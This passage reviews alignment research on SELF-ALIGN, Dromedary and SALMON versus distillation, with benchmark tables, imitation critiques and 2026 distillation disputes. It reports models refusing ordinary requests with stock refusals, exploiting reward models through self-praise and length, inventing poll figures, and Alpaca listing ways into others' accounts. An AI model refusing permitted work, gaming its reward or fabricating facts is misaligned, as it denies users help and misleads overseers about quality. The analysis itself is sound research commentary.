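TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit false answers from a model. In the version where the model writes its own answers, other models trained for the task judge whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. The table gives the share of answers judged to be both, next to the overall score on HHH Eval.

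| Model | Source of its training answers | TruthfulQA, true and informative | HHH Eval, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65b | None (base model) | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Alpaca-65b | text-davinci-003 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Dromedary | Itself | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| text-davinci-003 | People | 0.59 | – |
| Vicuna-13b | ChatGPT | 0.84 | – |
| ChatGPT | People | – | 0.87 |

Sun and colleagues trained the Alpaca in this table themselves instead of using the Stanford model. They fine-tuned LLaMA-65b with LoRA, as they did for Dromedary, so that both started from the same base model. Dromedary beat Alpaca on both tests. On TruthfulQA, Alpaca did worse than the base model, so learning from a teacher had made it less reliable. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher, because Dromedary also had about seven times as many training examples and was prompted to be candid.

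Vicuna, however, has a fifth of Dromedary's parameters and scored 0.84, about twice the 0.41 of its base model, LLaMA-13b. So for a team that could get ChatGPT's answers, avoiding a teacher meant a much lower score on this test.

Dromedary beat Alpaca on HHH Eval by about eight of some 200 questions. The two tied on helpfulness, and the lead came from harmlessness, where Dromedary scored 0.91 and Alpaca 0.76. An example from Sun and colleagues suggests why. When asked how to get into someone else's online accounts, text-davinci-003 and Dromedary refused, but Alpaca listed several methods. Alpaca was trained on text-davinci-003's answers to a broad mix of ordinary tasks, which probably included few refusals. SELF-ALIGN deliberately generated queries on sensitive subjects and had a rule for handling them.

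Sun and colleagues also report a record 69% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, well ahead of GPT-4. They asked Dromedary whether each possible answer was true or false and ranked the answers by the result, but took the figures for GPT-4 and other models from OpenAI's own report. Some of the lead may come from the way they questioned Dromedary, so this record deserves less weight.

GPT-4 rated the models' answers to a set of open-ended questions from the Vicuna project for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Dromedary beat Alpaca and text-davinci-003 but lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna. It did best on questions that need reasoning and worst on knowledge, role play and writing. One question was how many times a person blinks in a lifetime. Dromedary multiplied 10,000 to 12,000 blinks a day by the days in an average life and got 263 to 316 million. Alpaca started from 14,400 a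 day but arrived at 50 million, about an eighth of what that rate implies. Vicuna wrote the longest answer but gave no lifetime total.

Sun and colleagues left human evaluation for later, so no person outside the team rated any of these answers. GPT-4 may also have scored Vicuna higher because its answers sound like ChatGPT's. Such a bias can't explain the TruthfulQA result, which didn't involve GPT-4.

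Dromedary-2 closed the gap within months. It matched Vicuna-13b on TruthfulQA with a score of 0.84 and beat Vicuna-33b on MT-Bench, 7.37 to 7.13. But its base model was newer and much larger than that of either Vicuna model, and it also used the borrowed prompts and preferences.

### The case against imitation

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, argue that distillation gives a misleading impression of success. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers, most of them from ShareGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, LLaMA-13b's score fell from 20% to 15% after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

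The imitation models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. An imitation model gave a well-organised but entirely wrong answer when asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowdworkers', which is a reason to be careful with its scores for both Dromedary and Vicuna.

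Gudibande and colleagues think fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. If so, training a weak model on a strong model's answers may teach it to guess, because it has to state facts it never learned. This is the best argument for SELF-ALIGN's approach, since a base model trained on its own answers rarely has to state something it doesn't know.

Training on a teacher's answers can still help in some cases. When the researchers trained LLaMA-13b on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose to 27%. Their imitation models also became less toxic because they learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation is a good way to avoid expensive annotation if the base model is already strong. Vicuna's high score on TruthfulQA is consistent with these results, because a model can do well there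 by being cautious about popular misconceptions, and it can learn that caution from a teacher.

They also list Self-Instruct as an example of imitation. That is accurate for a project that trains another model on GPT-3's output, but Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on its own output.

### When a model's own answers are better

*SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) compared self-training and distillation more directly, using programming tasks. A base model writes a task, several solutions and a set of tests for each solution. The researchers run the tests and train the model only on solutions that pass.

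They ran this process with five base models and then trained the weaker ones on data from the stronger ones. They measured the percentage of problems each model solved at the first attempt on HumanEval+, a standard coding test. The weakest model, StarCoder2-3B, scored 35.4% after training on its own data and 34.1% after training on data from Llama-3-8B, which was slightly better at coding. It scored 42.1% with data from the much stronger DeepSeek-Coder-33B. In all four cases they could compare, a model did better with its own data than with data from the next stronger model. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text similar to what it would write itself, and that this advantage disappears once the model supplying the data is clearly better.

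The gap needed to make a teacher worthwhile varied. Llama-3-8B scored 42.7 with its own data and only 43.3 with data from CodeQwen1.5-7B, the strongest of the five models. Some of these differences are very small, since one point on HumanEval+ is less than two problems.

CodeQwen1.5-7B seems to be an exception to the rule. It scored 67.1 when trained on its own data and 65.9 when trained on answers from GPT-4o, a far stronger model, probably because only its own answers had been filtered by tests. In a smaller experiment, choosing CodeQwen's answers at random instead of keeping those that passed lowered its score from 65.2 to 61.6. SELF-ALIGN has no comparable filter, because no program can test whether a paragraph about prisons or plastic bottles is correct.

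### Disputes over distillation in 2026

One reason to avoid a teacher model is that its terms of use may restrict what can be done with its outputs. In 2023, OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models, and Taori and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for restricting Alpaca to academic research.

The disagreement has since become international. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms. Anthropic accepts distillation in general, and notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI widened the accusation to six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies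 Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

According to the agencies, distillation has made these companies' development much faster and cheaper. The agencies are a party to the dispute and their claim doesn't come from a controlled experiment, but it agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that a clearly stronger teacher is worth having. Anthropic also argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues found that some of ChatGPT's caution carried over, but Alpaca's reply about online accounts shows a refusal that didn't carry over. Whether safeguards carry over probably depends on whether the collected answers include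 refusals, and a company that wants coding or reasoning skills has little reason to collect those.

Teacher models are also getting harder to access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates from early evidence that new defences have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99%. Martindale describes buying conversations from third parties as a harder route to close. Vicuna's developers did not need to buy conversations, because users had already posted theirs on ShareGPT.

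SELF-ALIGN avoids the terms attached to a teacher model's answers, but the licence of its base model still applies. LLaMA's licence allowed only non-commercial research, so Dromedary, like Alpaca, was not available for commercial use.

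## Dependence on the base model, refusals and wordiness

SELF-ALIGN trains a model on its own answers, so the result depends on the quality of the base model, the patterns in the few exemplars, and the answer length requested in the prompt. Each of these has caused measurable problems.

### The base model as a ceiling

Principle engraving trains the model to match the base model's prompted answers, so its quality depends on theirs. Filtering out wrong answers could improve the training data, as SelfCodeAlign does for code with automatic tests. But even a perfect filter would leave no training examples for questions the base model never answers correctly.

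Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Dromedary's knowledge may be incomplete or out of date because LLaMA's is, and that it may repeat biases from LLaMA's training text. They also saw it invent information in breach of its own principles, and they warn against treating the procedure as a definitive guardrail. In *SALMON*, they report that even after reinforcement learning, Dromedary-2 still makes up unverified information and reasons incorrectly at times. They suggest adding outside fact-checking tools and document retrieval, which would supply knowledge that the base model lacks.

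In one published example, a user asked Dromedary whether Asians can be trusted. Dromedary said it couldn't give a definitive answer, then listed precise poll results that it attributed to the General Social Survey, Pew and Gallup. Dromedary can't look up polls, so it may well have invented the figures, and they don't answer the question even if they are real. Text-davinci-003, given the same question, replied that trust depends on the individual.

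Training can still raise a model above its base model's usual performance. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Dromedary-2 scored 66.3 when it could reason step by step before answering, while its base model, LLaMA-2-70b, scored 57.7. When the models had to answer immediately, Dromedary-2 scored 51.4 and the base model scored 53.1. Training seems to have improved the model's use of written reasoning but not its immediate answers, although the mathematics prompts in SALMON's reinforcement learning probably helped too.

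A better base model can also matter more than the method. LLaMA-2-70b scored 0.86 on HHH Eval before any training as an assistant, higher than the 0.83 scored by Dromedary, which is LLaMA-65b trained with SELF-ALIGN. Replacing LLaMA-65b with LLaMA-2-70b raised the score by 0.09, compared with 0.06 from applying SELF-ALIGN to LLaMA-65b.

*Capability or alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that all alignment methods share this dependence, because knowledge and reasoning come mainly from the first stage of training and fine-tuning mostly draws them out. This is a fair answer to the charge that SELF-ALIGN has a special weakness. The argument is weaker when SELF-ALIGN is compared with distillation, since a teacher model can supply some answers that the student could not have written.

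### Evidence from smaller models

The most direct outside test is *Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024), from Tsinghua University and Tencent AI Lab, which reproduced Dromedary-2 on LLaMA-2-7b without the reinforcement learning. This version scored 2.89 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.91 for the 70b model at the same stage. It was trained with only 7,500 prompts, about a twentieth of the original number, so model size explains only part of the gap. A reproduction on LLaMA-2-13b answered 51.7% of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 40.3% for the 7b version.

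They also compared the 7b model with AlpaGasus-2, a LLaMA-2-7b model trained on 9,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had selected for quality. AlpaGasus-2 scored 4.05 on MT-Bench and 36.8% on TruthfulQA. At this size, the model trained on a teacher's answers was better at conversation but slightly less truthful than the one trained on its own answers.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B. The model first learned from answers written by GPT-4 how to follow instructions. It then criticised and rewrote its own replies to harmful questions, and Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the rewrites. In the second half of the method, GPT-4o chose the better of two answers, and Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 of these choices without a separate reward model.

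The share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer (attack success) fell from 71% to 42%. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the loss in the second turn. Some outputs also ended in a loop of farewells such as "Have a great day! :)". Zhang traced this to the rewrites, many of which contained repeated emojis that the model had learned to imitate.

Zhang concludes that self-improvement is an "emergent property" that appears only in larger models. But the experiment used one model size, so it can't show a size threshold, and cleaner training data might have prevented the repetition. It also doesn't show how well an 8B model would judge its own answers, because GPT-4o gave the feedback. Larger models pick up verbal habits too, such as the reassuring stock phrases used by Bai and colleagues' assistant.

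Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested critique and rewriting without training. They suppressed the tendency to refuse in four assistants of 7 to 9 billion parameters, one of which reasons before it answers, by altering the models' internal activations. They gave each model 90 harmful prompts. The two models built on Llama made their answers much less harmful when they rewrote them, and the reasoning model did best. The answers from Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved little, often because the models' critiques missed the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

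The suppression of refusals might explain the difference, but parameter count can't, since the four models are nearly the same size. Suppressing refusals also cut Qwen-2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, but barely affected the Llama models.

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo found that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters could improve themselves over several rounds, which counts against a simple size threshold for self-improvement. The models discovered their own principles and learned to use them to refine answers, gaining about 0.3 on MT-Bench.

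None of these last three experiments tests SELF-ALIGN. SELF-ALIGN is easier for a small model in that the model never has to critique a draft, but harder in that it starts without any training in following instructions. SIGMA's results show that a capable 2026 model can improve itself, but that model had already been trained as an assistant.

### Stock refusals

*Step-On-Feet Tuning* also tested running SELF-ALIGN more than once. The researchers split their 7,500 prompts into three batches. In each round, the current model answered one batch with the sixteen principles and five exemplars in its prompt, and the researchers then trained it on those answers. After three rounds, 60.4% of its outputs resembled a stock refusal beginning "As an AI language model", although only two of the five exemplars were refusals.

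The refusals had little to do with what users wrote. When one user wanted to build a wooden enclosure for guinea pigs, the model replied that it lacked specific information about guinea pig enclosures and asked for more context. It gave the same reply, with the subject changed, to a question about planning observations in space missions. When a user called Carlos introduced himself as a student of Mandarin, the model said it lacked specific information about every person in the world. That wording probably comes from the exemplar about a private individual, where it makes sense.

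A modest bias can grow quickly under this procedure because the exemplars influence the answers again in every round. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of a stock refusal start at 1 to 5 and the exemplars double them. Training makes the doubled odds the model's default, and the exemplars double them again in the next round. After three rounds the odds are 8 to 5, so the refusal rate has risen from 17% to 62%.

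The researchers then wrote a more varied pool of 48 exemplars, of which five were refusals, and drew four at random for each batch of questions. This cut the refusal rate after three rounds to 23.4%, still about twice the share of refusals in the pool. After a single round, the new exemplars also raised the MT-Bench score from 2.89 to 3.97. Five exemplars therefore seem too few, at least for a small model.

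However, ChatGPT wrote about half the pool, and human annotators revised it. The repair therefore depended on the kind of existing assistant that SELF-ALIGN is meant to do without. People could presumably write all 48 exemplars themselves with little effort, but the study doesn't test whether that pool would work as well.

The 60.4% figure doesn't directly apply to the original Dromedary. Its base model was about nine times larger, the engraved model was trained on far more examples, and only one round used the exemplars. Verbose cloning also trained the final model on the engraved model's answers, but it used a different prompt, which contained no refusals for a model to copy.

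Sun and colleagues' TruthfulQA results contain an indirect sign that Dromedary itself was evasive. The test counts "I don't know" as truthful but not informative. The share of answers that were truthful but uninformative, calculated by subtracting the share that were both truthful and informative from the share that were truthful, was 17% for the engraved model, 11% for the final Dromedary, 4% for LLaMA-65b and zero for Vicuna-13b. For Dromedary-2 it was 14%, both before and after reinforcement learning. These figures include vague answers as well as refusals, so they are only a rough guide to evasion, but they suggest that uninformative answers accounted for part of Dromedary's high truthfulness score.

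A selected example in *SALMON* shows the same caution in response to an ordinary request. When prompted to speak as Elon Musk and explain why people need to go to Mars, Dromedary-2 generated a disclaimer that it couldn't fully emulate a real person, then a general list of reasons. After reinforcement learning, it responded in character.

Human feedback can also make a model refuse too much. Sun and colleagues describe LLaMA-2-Chat as over-cautious for this reason, and they trained it further with SALMON, using only principles about helpfulness. They present this as a way to reduce false refusals, but they report a rise in its MT-Bench score from 6.88 to 6.95 rather than a count of refusals.

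### Further rounds of self-training

*Model driven feedback could amplify alignment failures*, another LessWrong post, makes the general argument that training a model on its own outputs could magnify its faults, though it acknowledges that experiments had so far found more benefit than harm. In *Step-On-Feet Tuning*, a seven-round run with the varied pool of exemplars improved at first, reaching 4.52 on MT-Bench after the second round, but had fallen to 3.43 by the sixth and ended at 3.71.

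Other measures kept improving. When the researchers arranged the prompts from easy to hard, accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions rose from 37.8% to 47.4% over seven rounds. GPT-4 also preferred the final model's answers to text-davinci-003's in 50.5% of comparisons on 101 questions, up from 41.6% for a model trained for three rounds.

The researchers' explanation is that self-training narrows the range of words the model is likely to produce. Greater certainty helps when the model only has to choose an answer, but it makes written answers shorter and less informative. The exemplars are the only new information in the process, and after enough rounds the model has little left to learn from them. So the method may help only while the model answers better with exemplars in the prompt than without them. When the researchers started from a LLaMA-2-7b model that already had preference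 training, three rounds lowered its HHH Eval score from 0.774 to 0.710.

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, found a steeper collapse in reinforcement learning on programming tasks. In one diagnostic run, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from solving 25% of the tasks to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. A program marked the answers, so the model's poor judgement of its own work can't explain the fall. Lin saw the same rise and fall in shorter runs with several random seeds. Penalties for drifting too far from the earlier model didn't prevent the fall, but stopping each run near its peak helped.

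Lin's study is more relevant to SALMON than to SELF-ALIGN, which uses no reinforcement learning and was not tested in the study. For SALMON, Sun and colleagues planned two full passes through their data, but they usually got their best results after 100 to 200 steps.

### From short answers to long ones

SELF-ALIGN's first problem with length was that its answers were too short. Verbose cloning lengthened them, with mixed effects on Sun and colleagues' tests:

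| Dromedary | HHH Eval, overall | TruthfulQA, truthful | TruthfulQA, truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before verbose cloning | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| After verbose cloning | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

After verbose cloning, Dromedary wrote better answers by the SELF-ALIGN paper's measures but was worse at ranking answers that others had written, particularly by trustworthiness. The paper calls this loss on multiple-choice tests a "verbose tax", after "alignment tax", a term for the loss of ability that can come with training a model to behave well. The paper leaves the cause open. One possibility is that the final model learned only from the engraved model's longer answers, which that model wrote without the sixteen principles in its prompt.

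On HHH Eval, the loss was about four questions out of some 200. Most of it was in the miscellaneous category, and the harmlessness and honesty scores did not change. The small fall in truthfulness on TruthfulQA may have a simpler explanation, which is that longer answers make more claims, any of which can be wrong. Longer answers are also more likely to contain something informative, which fits the rise in the last column.

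These results don't show whether people would find the longer answers thorough or padded. GPT-4 rated the open-ended answers partly on their detail, so it would tend to favour the detailed answers verbose cloning was meant to produce.

Dromedary-2 kept the preference for fuller answers but did not need the verbose cloning stage of training, because the exemplar taken from Vicuna's code led the model to give such answers from the start. LLaMA-2's context window, twice as long as LLaMA's, also left more room for them.

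### SALMON's rules and its length bonus

During SALMON's reinforcement learning, the assistant praised itself, gave high-level advice instead of concrete solutions, and taught too much, for example by adding similar worked examples after solving a mathematics problem. Sun and colleagues wrote a rule against each habit.

They tested the rule against self-praise separately, on pairs of answers that people had already compared for helpfulness, adding a sentence of self-praise to mislead the reward model. With ordinary principles about helpfulness, the reward model's choice matched the human one only 17.3% of the time, far worse than chance. With a rule against answers that comment on themselves, agreement rose to 89.8%. On pairs without the added self-praise, the rule lowered agreement slightly, from 72.1% to 69.8%.

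This is strong evidence that a written rule can fix a known fault. But the researchers had to find the fault by reading outputs before they could write the rule, so the method still needs people to watch for new faults.

The reward also included a bonus for length. For an answer of n tokens, the addition to the score was

c × n / 1024

where c was 5 for general questions and −2 for reasoning problems. An 800-token answer to a general question therefore gained about 3.9 points, and a 400-token answer about 2.0. On a reasoning problem, the longer answer lost about 1.6 points and the shorter one 0.8. Sun and colleagues added the bonus because their model sometimes struggled to tell which of two answers was more helpful. They had observed that users and assistants trained with RLHF tend to prefer longer answers, which often examine a question more fully.

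The negative bonus and the rule against over-teaching both discouraged padding in answers to reasoning problems, but for general questions the bonus rewarded every extra token, regardless of content. In one published example, a user asks what superposition is in quantum physics and how it relates to entanglement. Before reinforcement learning, Dromedary-2 answered in two short paragraphs. Afterwards, its answer was more than twice as long, with a summary and four numbered points, including one about applications that the user hadn't asked for.

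If model judges also give longer answers higher scores, the bonus trained Dromedary-2 to write longer answers that its GPT-4 judge would reward anyway. Its higher MT-Bench score after reinforcement learning may therefore reflect better answers, longer answers or both, and Sun and colleagues don't separate the two effects. HumanEval is less open to this problem because it tests whether a program works. Dromedary-2 solved 40.6% of its problems at the first attempt, compared with 31.5% for LLaMA-2-70b, so at least some of its improvement over the base model doesn't depend on a judge scoring long answers higher.
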